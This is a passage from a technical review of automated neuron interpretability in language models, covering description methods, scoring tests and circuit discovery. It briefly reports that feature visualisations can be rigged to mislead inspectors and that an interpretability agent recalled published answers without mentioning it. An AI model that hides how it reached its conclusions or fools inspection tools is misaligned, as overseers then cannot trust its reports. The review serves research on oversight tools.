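They also tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, a language model reads a description and writes five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not. The description passes if the first group has the higher average activation. For the output test, the researchers amplify the unit while the model writes text, and do the same for two random units. A judge model then has to pick out the text that fits the description, and would be right a third of the time by guessing. For 2,560 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pass rates were as follows:

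| Description based on | Input test | Output test |
|---|---|---|
| Most activating texts (MaxAct) | 85.6% | 36.9% |
| Transluce's best candidate | 89.8% | 39.0% |
| Output vector (VocabProj) | 71.2% | 45.8% |
| Amplifying the neuron (TokenChange) | 74.0% | 43.8% |
| All three kinds of data, given to one explainer | 86.2% | 41.8% |
| All three descriptions, joined together | 84.9% | 44.6% |

The usual descriptions barely beat guessing on the output test, so they are almost no help in predicting what amplifying a neuron will do. The new methods do better, but even the best fails more than half the time. In the table, Transluce's descriptions do best on the input test and VocabProj does best on the output test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues conclude that combining methods works best on both tests, which is true of the SAE features they tested in Gemma-2 but not of the results in the table.

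The low output scores may be partly due to the test. A single neuron usually changes the residual stream only a little, and amplifying it enough to change the text can push the model into an unnatural state. VocabProj also captures only a neuron's direct effect on the token scores, so it works worse in early layers, where neurons mostly supply information to later layers. And Gur-Arieh and colleagues didn't distinguish between promoting and suppressing a concept. That matters for gated neurons such as the "John" neuron, which promotes its token through negative activations.

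VocabProj takes very little computation because it needs only the model's weights. For all the neurons in Gemma-2 2B, it takes an estimated 2.8 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with 3.9 × 10¹⁶ for running MaxAct on 25,000 texts of 128 tokens. The estimate for TokenChange is lower still, at 9.9 × 10¹³, but it seems to omit the need for a separate run of 1,024 tokens for each neuron. MaxAct covers every neuron in one pass through its 3.2 million tokens, so beyond about 3,100 neurons, TokenChange would have to process more text than MaxAct. TokenChange therefore takes little computation for a few neurons, but probably not for a whole model.

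### Several descriptions for one neuron

When an explainer model has to write a single description of a neuron that responds to Korean text, citations and HTTP requests, it either describes only one of them or writes something vague enough to cover all three. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) therefore allows several descriptions per unit. It scores how well the descriptions fit and, separately, how distinct the concepts are, and it reports that its descriptions are more accurate than those from existing methods.

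Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extend this approach in *NeuronScope*. GPT-4o first writes long, deliberately inclusive descriptions of the texts that most activate a neuron, then splits them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol '#'". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. In each of up to five rounds, GPT-4o then receives the earlier versions with their scores and writes eight new candidates, and only the highest-scoring one is kept.

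They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and a little over two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rounds of revision raised the average correlation by about 0.05 to 0.10. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508, and in layer 25 of Qwen from 0.475 to 0.574. Everything else stayed the same, so this comparison measures what revision adds. It doesn't show that several descriptions are better than one, because both versions had several. The neurons tested were the 200 in each layer that fired most often, so the results may not hold for others.

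Liu and colleagues' examples raise doubts about the splitting. For neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama, a single description in Transluce's style lists Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla and other American towns, often near the name of a university. A reader might summarise this as "American college towns". NeuronScope gives the neuron three meanings: the token "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place in the world. The last includes the other two, so the three are hardly separate concepts, and the single description seems more informative.

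One of the initial descriptions of another neuron, number 8893 in the same layer, was that it fires on words such as "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. They cover the symbols "#" and "+", comments, and faulty or unfinished code. The number of meanings found therefore depends on how the program splits and groups sentences, as well as on the neuron. The method also takes a lot of computation. Five rounds of eight candidates for each of five meanings come to about 200 candidates per neuron, compared with Transluce's 25 for each sign.

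A list of meanings also omits how strongly the neuron responds to each. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) addresses this for vision models by describing a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. For example, 7 × "dog" + 3 × "pet" predicts an activation of 10 for a pet dog and 3 for a cat. The weights are part of the description, so a simulator doesn't have to estimate how strongly "pets" should activate the neuron.

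### Agents that run their own experiments

The explainer model in these methods bases its description only on the texts or images the program gives it. If every strongly activating photograph it receives shows a dog on grass, it can't determine whether the neuron responds to the dog, the grass or the combination. A researcher would check whether a photograph of a dog on sand also activates the neuron.

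MAIA, which Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024), can do this. It gives GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, a set of tools and a question such as "What does neuron 42 activate for?" According to Atkinson and Feucht, MAIA can retrieve the images that activate a neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit an image, have another copy of GPT-4V describe an image, and record results. It proposes and runs an experiment, then uses the activations to choose the next one. For the dog on grass, it could replace the grass with sand in one image, remove the dog in another and compare the activations.

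Shaham and colleagues compared MAIA's descriptions of neurons with those from MILAN and from people who had the same tools as MAIA. For each of the three descriptions of a neuron, GPT-4 wrote seven image prompts that should activate the neuron and seven unrelated ones. Another copy of GPT-4 saw all 42 prompts and chose, for each description, the seven that should activate the neuron most and the seven that should activate it least. If the description is good, images from the first seven should activate the neuron much more than images from the other seven. Pooling the prompts tests each description on images suggested by the other descriptions as well as its own.

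MAIA was also used for practical tasks. In one, an image classifier had to recognise dog breeds against backgrounds that could mislead it. MAIA selected neurons that responded to one breed whatever the background. A simple classifier using only those neurons did better on the test images than one using all the neurons, so in this case the neuron descriptions were accurate enough to be useful.

Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA needs human supervision because it can look for evidence that confirms its first guess or draw conclusions from too few images. Its tools can also mislead it. If the image generator draws a bad picture of a dog on sand, a low activation may only mean that the picture was bad. Atkinson and Feucht add that MAIA's main test, like correlation, checks only when a neuron fires, not how its activation affects the network's output.

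Later systems use agents on language models. Liu and colleagues mention SAGE (2025), which describes SAE features, and KnowThyself (2026), which lets users ask questions about a model in a chat and draws on several interpretability methods. Goodfire also used agents to write descriptions for its November 2026 study of neurons. NeuronScope calls its components agents, but they revise sentences using scores on existing texts and, unlike MAIA, don't design new inputs to test a hypothesis.

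### Functions with known answers

If a program's description of a real neuron scores poorly, it is hard to tell whether the program missed a simple pattern or there was none to find. Researchers can address this by testing the program on artificial units whose behaviour they chose in advance. Bills and colleagues wrote 19 "neuron puzzles" for this purpose, and Shaham and colleagues built artificial vision neurons. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions of those vision neurons to MILAN's, and slightly preferred them to descriptions written by people.

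The largest effort of this kind is FIND (2023), a benchmark by Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues. It contains functions on numbers and text, each with a correct description. An agent can choose inputs and see the outputs, but not the code. In their tests, agents built on language models often identified a function's overall behaviour but missed local details. Suppose a function returns 2x + 1 except between 5 and 6, where it returns 0. An agent that tries only 0, 10 and 20 will see no exception and report 2x + 1. An agent could miss exceptions in a neuron's behaviour in the same way, and nobody has a correct description of the neuron to check the agent's answer against.

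Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar test of SASC, a program by Singh, Hsu and colleagues that summarises the short phrases to which a unit responds most. Each artificial unit measured how close a text was to a phrase such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered the right description for 88% of the units, and for about 67% when the researchers added a lot of noise or restricted the texts it could use. Atkinson and Feucht suspect that the results are somewhat inflated, because the texts came from the same dataset as the phrases. The units were also easy to describe because a short phrase defined each one. Judging by the scores for GPT-2, the same is not true of its neurons.

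## How can one tell whether a description is true?

Researchers don't know the correct description of a real neuron in advance, so they have to test a description by what they can predict from it. There are several ways to do this, and a false description can pass any one of them. Researchers can have a language model use the description to simulate the neuron, then correlate the simulated activations with the real ones, as OpenAI did. They can also check whether the description picks out the passages on which the neuron fires, write new passages that should make it fire, or change its activation and see what happens to the model's output.

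### Telling firing passages from silent ones

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the simulator has to make a prediction for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, proposed tests that take less compute because they need only a yes-or-no answer. In detection, a language model is given the description and a passage, and judges whether the unit fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked, and judges whether the description fits those tokens.

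The two tests catch different mistakes. Suppose a neuron fires on plural nouns, but only in recipes, and its description is just "plural nouns". In fuzzing, the judge correctly accepts a mark on "onions" and rejects a mark on "the", so the description does well. In detection, the description does badly because almost every passage contains a plural noun, so the judge would say yes to nearly all of them.

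With Llama 70B as the judge and 100 passages per unit, detection costs about $588 for 100,000 units and fuzzing $676, compared with $3,600 for the cheaper form of simulation. Using detection to test one description of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $2,700, a tiny fraction of what crowd workers would cost. Paulo and colleagues also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages. The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection. The correlation was 0.32 for an even cheaper test, in which a small model measures how similar the description is to each passage.

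Paulo and colleagues designed these tests for SAE units, which are exactly zero on most text, so it is clear when one fires. Neurons in current language models are rarely exactly zero, and gated neurons can have large negative activations. Anyone who applies detection to neurons has to choose a threshold, and the score then does not measure how strongly the neuron fires above it.

### When the neuron rarely fires

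Paulo and colleagues compared methods using 100 passages that activated each unit and 100 that didn't. But in practice a neuron may activate on only one passage in 1,000, so a good result on this evenly split test is much less impressive.

Suppose a description flags 95% of the passages that make a neuron fire and wrongly flags 5% of those that don't. If the neuron fires on 100 out of 100,000 passages, the description flags 95 of those 100 and 4,995 of the other 99,900. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged passages, or about 2%, make the neuron fire. On a test with equal numbers of passages that do and don't make the neuron fire, 95% of the flags would be right.

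The description has some value, since a flagged passage is still about 19 times as likely as an average one to make the neuron fire, but it is a poor account of when the neuron fires. For even half of its flags to be right, it would need to be right on about 99.9% of silent passages, and 100 silent passages are too few to establish that.

Random passages on which a neuron is silent also tend to be easy tests of its description. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, gives the example of a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is described as firing on "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five excerpts that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones. If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is a 99.5% chance that none of the five random excerpts does. The description would then get a perfect score, although half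 of what it covers is wrong.

### Do the scores notice a damaged description?

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examined 18 ways of scoring descriptions. Its first example uses a neuron that fires on pets and a set of six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of images activating the neuron that fit the description, and precision is the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron. IoU is the overlap score from Network Dissection, applied here to whole images.

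| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a neuron responds to pets and nothing else, the description "animal" has perfect recall and "dog" has perfect precision, so neither measure alone can single out "pet". In a very common kind of study, people see only the images that most activate a neuron and say whether the description fits them. This measures recall, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

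Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two sanity checks. They took the correct labels for a neuron, which mark the inputs that contain its concept, and removed half of them at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. Separately, they added labels to random inputs until there were twice as many, to imitate a description that is too broad. A sound measure should give the damaged labels a lower score. The table shows how often several measures did so, averaged over tests on vision and language models. "Balanced accuracy" is the average of the accuracy on inputs where the neuron fires and the accuracy on inputs where it doesn't.

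| Measure | Score fell when labels were removed | Score fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation, half the inputs strongly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five measures passed both checks, in these tests and on simulated neurons: correlation, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most of the others failed because of neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires on one input in 1,000 and the description covers twice as many inputs as it should, accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.9% and balanced accuracy to 99.95%, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67.

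Correlation therefore passes, but not in the form that OpenAI used. Atkinson and Feucht explain that OpenAI mixed strongly activating excerpts with random ones because neurons fire so rarely that a random sample may contain almost no firing. The mixture solves that problem but makes the score behave more like recall. Detection has a similar weakness, because it measures accuracy on equal numbers of passages with and without firing, which is the same as balanced accuracy.

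Oikarinen and colleagues point out that one can still test extra firing inputs and correct for them afterwards. In the example above, one might test 100 firing passages and 1,000 silent ones, then count each silent passage about 100 times. A single false alarm would then count as about 100, lowering the estimated precision to roughly one half. Because this makes the estimate very noisy, measuring precision well for a neuron that rarely fires takes many thousands of silent passages, or a deliberate search for near misses.

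Passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement. A further test used units whose correct description was known, mostly neurons in a model's final layer. Ordinary correlation was best at ranking correct descriptions above wrong ones, with an average score of 0.88 out of 1, while correlation on the mixed sample scored 0.66. Hidden neurons may behave differently, and nobody knows their correct descriptions. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore scores descriptions of image neurons by an activation rate that requires no correct labels.

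### What the strongest examples hide

Most programs describe a neuron from the inputs that activate it most, but those inputs can be misleading even when they share an obvious theme. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that the sentences that most activated what they call neuron 221 of BERT had a different theme in each source of text. The sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and reported events, such as a battle in 1940 or a record contract in 2010. Those from novels described characters taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

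The neurons examined had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. Two people looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, but also in 82% of the sets of sentences that lay furthest along a random direction, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets.

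This happens partly because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along any direction often come from the same cluster at the edge of the collection, so they share a theme whether or not the direction means anything. Each collection occupies a different region of the space, so the cluster at its edge has a different theme. People are also quick to see patterns, as the 14% for random sets suggests.

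These "neurons" are coordinates of BERT's final state, not neurons of an MLP layer. The architecture gives no axis of that state a special role, so it is unsurprising that the coordinates looked no more meaningful than random directions. The result doesn't show that the same is true of MLP neurons, but the warning about strongest examples still applies to them. A theme shared by those examples is weak evidence until it also appears in another collection of text and at lower activations.

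Paulo and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in SAE units. Descriptions written from the passages that activated a unit most strongly were specific, but they missed many of the passages that activated it weakly. Descriptions written from examples across the whole range of activation covered more of those weak cases, though some were too vague to be informative. If the test also uses only the strongest examples, the narrow description looks better.

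### Pictures of a neuron's favourite input

For vision models, researchers can create an image that activates a neuron more strongly than any existing example. To make this image, called a feature visualisation, they start from random noise and repeatedly adjust the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) shows that the image can be unrelated to what the neuron does on photographs.

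A unit can be built so that its feature visualisation is misleading. One such unit combines a feather detector, a doughnut detector and a small classifier that recognises whether the input is a photograph or an artificial picture. On photographs it responds to feathers, but its feature visualisation shows a doughnut. The same trick was used to scramble the feature visualisations for the whole last layer of InceptionV1, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A company could in principle use this to mislead an inspector who relied on feature visualisations.

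Most studies use networks that nobody has tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues' second experiment, on an unaltered InceptionV1, matters more. It compared the activations caused by the artificial picture for each class with those caused by photographs of the same class. Through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations differed about as much as those for photographs of unrelated classes, and they became more similar only in the last third. An artificial picture of a cat apparently activates the cat unit through a different path from a photograph of a cat.

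Geirhos and colleagues also prove that knowing the inputs at which a function is highest and lowest gives almost no information about its values elsewhere, unless one already knows a lot about the function. For an arbitrary network, no method of interpreting feature visualisations is guaranteed to predict those values better than always guessing the midpoint between the two extremes. They conclude that feature visualisations are useful for finding hypotheses but not for confirming them. Olah and colleagues' work on curve neurons holds up well by this standard because it used feature visualisations as only one of several kinds of evidence.

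### OpenAI's most confident descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested several of these concerns on 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose descriptions were among OpenAI's best, with scores of at least 0.8. They looked for two kinds of error.

To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To find false negatives, they searched a large body of text for tokens on which the neuron fired and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the description covered them. The neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence. It also fired in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

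The average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the examples that should have activated a neuron according to its description didn't. The average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions missed half of the cases in which the neuron fired. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with random neurons, so OpenAI's descriptions clearly contain information. The standard was strict, because any activation above zero, however weak, counted as firing.

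Some errors also come from ambiguous wording. Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the vague phrase "related to". It is similarly unclear whether "pizza and related food items" covers all Italian food or just mozzarella. A reader must decide what such a description means before judging whether it is true. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions.

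### Changing the neuron

Even if a description perfectly predicts when a neuron fires, the model may not use that neuron. Huang and colleagues tested for this with interchange interventions. For example, while the model processed "The year after 2023 is", they would replace the activations of supposed number neurons with those from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons carry the year, the model should now answer 2001.

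They chose neurons for each task in three ways: at random, by OpenAI's descriptions, or by how well their activations tracked the relevant words. In most tasks, the neurons chosen by OpenAI's descriptions had about as little effect as random ones. They had more effect than random ones only in a task with numbers, and even there they had far less effect than the neurons chosen by their activations. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked the relevant words accounted for 80% of the layer's effect.

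So the layers did contain groups of neurons that mattered, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer in the predicted way. They take this as evidence against explaining models by single neurons, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 200 neurons contribute to the same computation, changing one shouldn't be enough to change the answer, even if each is accurately described.

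Paulo and colleagues' intervention score instead tests claims about how a unit affects what the model writes. They increase the unit's activation while the model generates text, then measure how much that text raises the probability a judge model assigns to the description. They compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by similar amounts. Otherwise, a very strong intervention could score highly just by making the model repeat a single word, which is easy to describe.

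A unit can have a high intervention score even if it does poorly on other tests. One SAE unit in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but there is no simple description of the texts on which it fires. Units with low fuzzing scores generally had slightly higher intervention scores. A description can also be right about when a unit fires and still fail an output test, so failing that test doesn't refute it.

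### Scoring without the description

Some tests contain clues to the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen examined fuzzing tests of SAE units on Neuronpedia, a public site for such data. In the GPT-2 tests, silent passages had an average of 3.6 marked tokens and firing passages had 1.9. A rule that only counts the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions. Chen had supplied this rule with the number of marks in the silent passages, but a version without that information still scored higher than the language models on 500 new units, by 0.902 to 0.844.

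Token position in the same GPT-2 passages would also help with simulation. In passages that made a unit fire, the strongest activation was on the middle token 91% of the time, and always guessing that token gave a correlation of 0.732 without any description. For 400 of OpenAI's neurons, knowing only the average activation of each excerpt would be enough to reach a correlation of 0.288, while GPT-4's simulator reached 0.160.

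The language models may not have used these clues. When Chen removed them from the marks, the score from one judge, Llama 3.1 70B, hardly changed. Chen also didn't find that the clues caused units or methods to be ranked in the wrong order. But the clues make a score hard to interpret on its own, since even a seemingly good score of 0.84 is below the 0.97 that one gets by counting marks.

An easy remedy is to repeat the test with descriptions from other units. On passages cut so that the token with the strongest activation could be anywhere, a commercial model called Jev got a correlation of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, it got 0.197 and 0.017. The scores with the right descriptions are low, but almost all of each score depends on the description.

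Shuffling doesn't show that the units themselves are important. Chen cites a 2026 finding by Heap and colleagues that SAEs trained on transformers with random weights get similar scores to those trained on real, trained transformers, so a description can be true of a unit even in a network that has learned nothing.

### Judging an agent's explanations

Agents that design their own experiments produce longer and more varied explanations, which are harder to score. An obvious test is whether an agent can reproduce published findings. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), Haklay, Prakash and colleagues built such an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and gave it parts of models, mainly attention heads, from six published analyses. GPT-5 judged whether the agent's explanations matched the human ones.

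The agent did fairly well, but at least one of the tasks was compromised. It concerned how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When asked directly, Claude could list the relevant attention heads and their roles from memory. GPT-5 also showed signs of remembering them. This would have been hard to notice from the agent's work, because Claude never mentioned recognising the task, usually avoided the published terms, and still made mistakes.

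To see whether the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it did use the evidence. Below that level its accuracy hardly fell, either because the agent could still find the pattern despite the noise or because it already knew the answer.

The published answers weren't always right. Earlier researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous token, but over 150 ordinary texts, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that reported the head's behaviour accurately would lose marks. A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go, scored about as well as the agent. That may mean experiments add little, or that comparing final answers gives no credit for good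 experiments.

Haklay and colleagues propose a test that needs no human answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output, so one can check whether an agent has grouped the right heads together. The groups in the published analyses did much better on this test than random groups, and the agent's groups usually scored in between. But the test doesn't check the group's description, so a correct group with a wrong description would still pass.

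Memorisation is a smaller risk for most neurons, because few have a published explanation that a model could have learned. But OpenAI's descriptions have been public since 2023, and Chen notes that Jev may have trained on them. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on SAE research, hides its evaluation texts from the agents. However, some of the expert-chosen units used for comparison come from public Neuronpedia presets. The experts' units were also checked on the hidden texts, which gives the experts an advantage. A safer test would use a newly trained model, or artificial units with known behaviour, so that there are no published explanations to remember.

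### Which tests support which claim

"This is a plural neuron" can mean several things, and they need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| It fires more on plural nouns than on other text | Detection, or newly written sentences, with a clearly better result than shuffled descriptions get |
| It fires on plural nouns and on little else | High precision and recall on several collections of ordinary text, including weak activations and near misses |
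| Its firing makes plural verbs more likely | Raising and lowering its activation within the normal range |
| The model uses it to choose "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" | Swapping its activation with the one from "The secretary near the cars", alone and together with similar neurons |

Newly written sentences alone can't support the second claim. If a neuron fires on all plural nouns and its description is "plural animals", every sentence written to fit the description will activate it, even though the description is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using newly written sentences to measure precision and ordinary text to measure recall, which is essentially what Huang and colleagues did.

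Passing a later test also doesn't mean that a neuron would pass the earlier ones. The reputation unit, for example, would probably pass the third test and fail the second. A neuron that responds to plural nouns, animal names and HTML could still help the model choose "have" in this sentence, because only the plural noun is present. To explain a particular answer, it may be enough to know what the neuron responds to in that text.

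## How are the neurons behind a particular answer found and joined into a circuit?

Explaining why a model writes "have" after "The secretaries near the cars" first requires finding the neurons involved among hundreds of thousands. The goal is to find a circuit, a small set of connected parts that accounts for a behaviour. Arora and colleagues treat a circuit as a graph whose nodes are neurons or other units, such as SAE features, and whose edges measure how much one node influences another. The same neuron at two positions in the text counts as two nodes, because it may play a different role at "secretaries" than at "cars".

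### Two scores for a circuit

There are two ways to test a circuit. One can ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour survives, or ablate the circuit itself and see whether the behaviour disappears. Let m be the score of interest, here the logit of "have" minus the logit of "has", averaged over a set of test sentences. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(C̄) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

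Here m(M) is the score of the whole model and m(∅) is the score with every node set to its average. For m(C), only the nodes in the circuit keep their real activations, and for m(C̄), only the nodes outside it do. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness is good, despite the name. (The formula that Arora and colleagues print for running a circuit ablates the nodes inside it. This is a misprint, since their text correctly says to ablate the nodes outside.)

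Suppose three neurons, A, B and C, affect the score, which is 1 when all three are ablated. A and B carry the same signal, so restoring either or both raises the score by 3. Restoring C lowers it by 1, so the whole model scores 3.

| Circuit | Score with only the circuit | Score without the circuit | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1.5 |
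| A and B | 4 | 0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| A, B and C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The circuit made of A and C has perfect faithfulness, but removing both neurons doesn't hurt the model, because B takes over. Only the completeness score shows that B is missing from the circuit. Faithfulness can also exceed 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) attributes this to ablating neurons that suppress the answer on balance, as C does here.

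### From two million runs to one backward pass

The most direct way to find the nodes is activation patching, which applies an interchange intervention to one neuron at a time. It replaces the neuron's activation with the one from a counterfactual sentence, such as "The secretary near the cars", and measures how much m changes. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons and the sentence has five tokens, so testing every node would take over two million runs.

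ACDC, an early program published by Arthur Conmy and colleagues in 2023, used activation patching to find the important connections between parts of a model coarser than neurons, but *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach as computationally expensive.

Attribution patching replaces the separate runs with an estimate. A single backward pass from the score m calculates the gradient for every neuron, which is how fast m changes as that neuron's activation changes. Multiplying this gradient by the difference between the neuron's original and counterfactual activations estimates the effect of swapping them. The method takes two ordinary runs and one backward pass, however many neurons there are, but it assumes that m changes at a constant rate between the two activations.

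Suppose m rises one for one with a neuron's activation up to 2.5 and then stays flat. The activation is 4 on the original sentence and 0 on the counterfactual, so the true effect is 2.5. But the gradient at 4 is zero, so attribution patching estimates the effect as zero.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by measuring the gradient at several points between the two activations:

attribution(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × average of ∂m/∂v over n steps from v(x′) to v(x)

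Here v(x) is the activation on the original sentence and v(x′) is the activation on the counterfactual. In the example, four steps give gradients of 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, so the estimate is 4 × 0.5, or 2. Ten steps give 2.4. Dai and colleagues used the same idea to find knowledge neurons in BERT. Each step needs its own backward pass, and Arora and colleagues used ten steps.

RelP needs only one backward pass because it changes how the gradient is calculated. It treats each nonlinear operation as multiplication by a constant, the factor that the operation applied on this input. In the example, the flat stretch turned 4 into 2.5, a factor of 0.625. RelP would use 0.625 as the gradient and get 4 × 0.625, or exactly 2.5. The estimate isn't always exact, though. If the counterfactual activation were 3, the true effect would be zero, but the estimate would be (4 − 3) × 0.625, or 0.625.

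The formula is otherwise the same as for attribution patching:

attribution(v) = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v, with the gradient taken through the frozen model

Arora and colleagues treat the operations in Llama as follows:

| Operation | What the model computes | What RelP holds constant |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | xᵢ / √(ε + average of x²) | The divisor |
| SiLU | z × σ(z), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) | σ(z) |
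| Attention | Weighted sum of values from earlier positions | The attention weights |
| Gate times up input | Product of two numbers that both depend on x | Nothing, but it halves the gradient |

Halving the gradients prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 2 by 3, the gradient is 3 for the first factor and 2 for the second. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 6 and 6, a total of 12 for an output of 6. With halved gradients, each factor contributes 3, so the contributions add up to the output. Only the backward pass changes, and researchers still test the resulting circuit by ablating nodes in the original model.

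Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which one person gives something to another. For the outputs of GPT-2 Large's MLP layers, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention. Arora and colleagues tested RelP on a benchmark of circuits built from attention heads and whole MLP layers, where it did about as well on average as a standard linear estimate that needs no special rules. RelP therefore seems most useful where the ordinary gradient is least reliable.

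Freezing the attention weights also means that the method can't explain why the attention head attended to "secretaries" instead of "cars", though it can trace information from "secretaries" to the last position.

### The neurons behind "have"

Arora and colleagues tested these methods on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used four sentence templates, including the one about the secretaries and one in which the verb agrees with the nearer noun ("The athlete that the managers" should continue with "like"). For each template, they scored the nodes on 300 sentence pairs, kept the nodes with the highest attribution, and measured faithfulness and completeness on 40 other pairs.

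With integrated gradients, circuits made of MLP neurons were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of the coordinates of the MLP layers' outputs, but still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. RelP eliminated that difference, and about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. The advantage over output coordinates also appeared in two Gemma 2 models. Neurons still did well when the program had no counterfactual sentences and measured each activation from zero instead, which matters because most real text has no matched alternative.

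Inspecting a 500-node circuit for the secretaries template gave them a rough outline of a mechanism. At "secretaries" and "near", the important neurons are mostly in the middle layers and represent whether the noun is plural. For example, neuron 4140 in layer 17 fires positively on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the important neurons are in the last layers and represent the form of the upcoming verb.

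But the automatic description of that neuron's positive activations refers to words indicating "qualities or categories" and omits the plural. Arora and colleagues recognised the plural by reading the texts that activate the neuron most. The test also ablated only MLP neurons and left every attention head working, so the 200 neurons are enough to control the choice of verb only with the help of attention.

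A circuit also needs edges between its neurons. To measure the influence of an earlier neuron s on a later neuron t, Arora and colleagues multiply the activation of s by the gradient of t with respect to s, and freeze the neurons in between so that only direct influence counts. They then divide the result by t's activation and multiply it by t's attribution, which is its contribution to the final score. For example, if t has an activation of 4, of which s supplied 1, and t contributes 2 to the final score, the edge accounts for ¼ × 2, or 0.5, of that score.

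The circuit is much less sparse in its connections than in its neurons. A circuit built from the top 1,000 neurons, which have up to 500,000 possible connections, needed about 100,000 of those connections to reach just over 80% faithfulness. That is too many for a person to read, although they could look through 200 neurons in an afternoon.

### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

A harder test is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", which a model might answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then naming its capital. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model answers this question using cross-layer transcoders, a kind of learned unit, and found a separate group of units for each step. Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

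They explained the sum of the five highest logits and kept every neuron that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum, which left 257. From these they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state, as expected if these neurons supply the state and later ones look up its capital.

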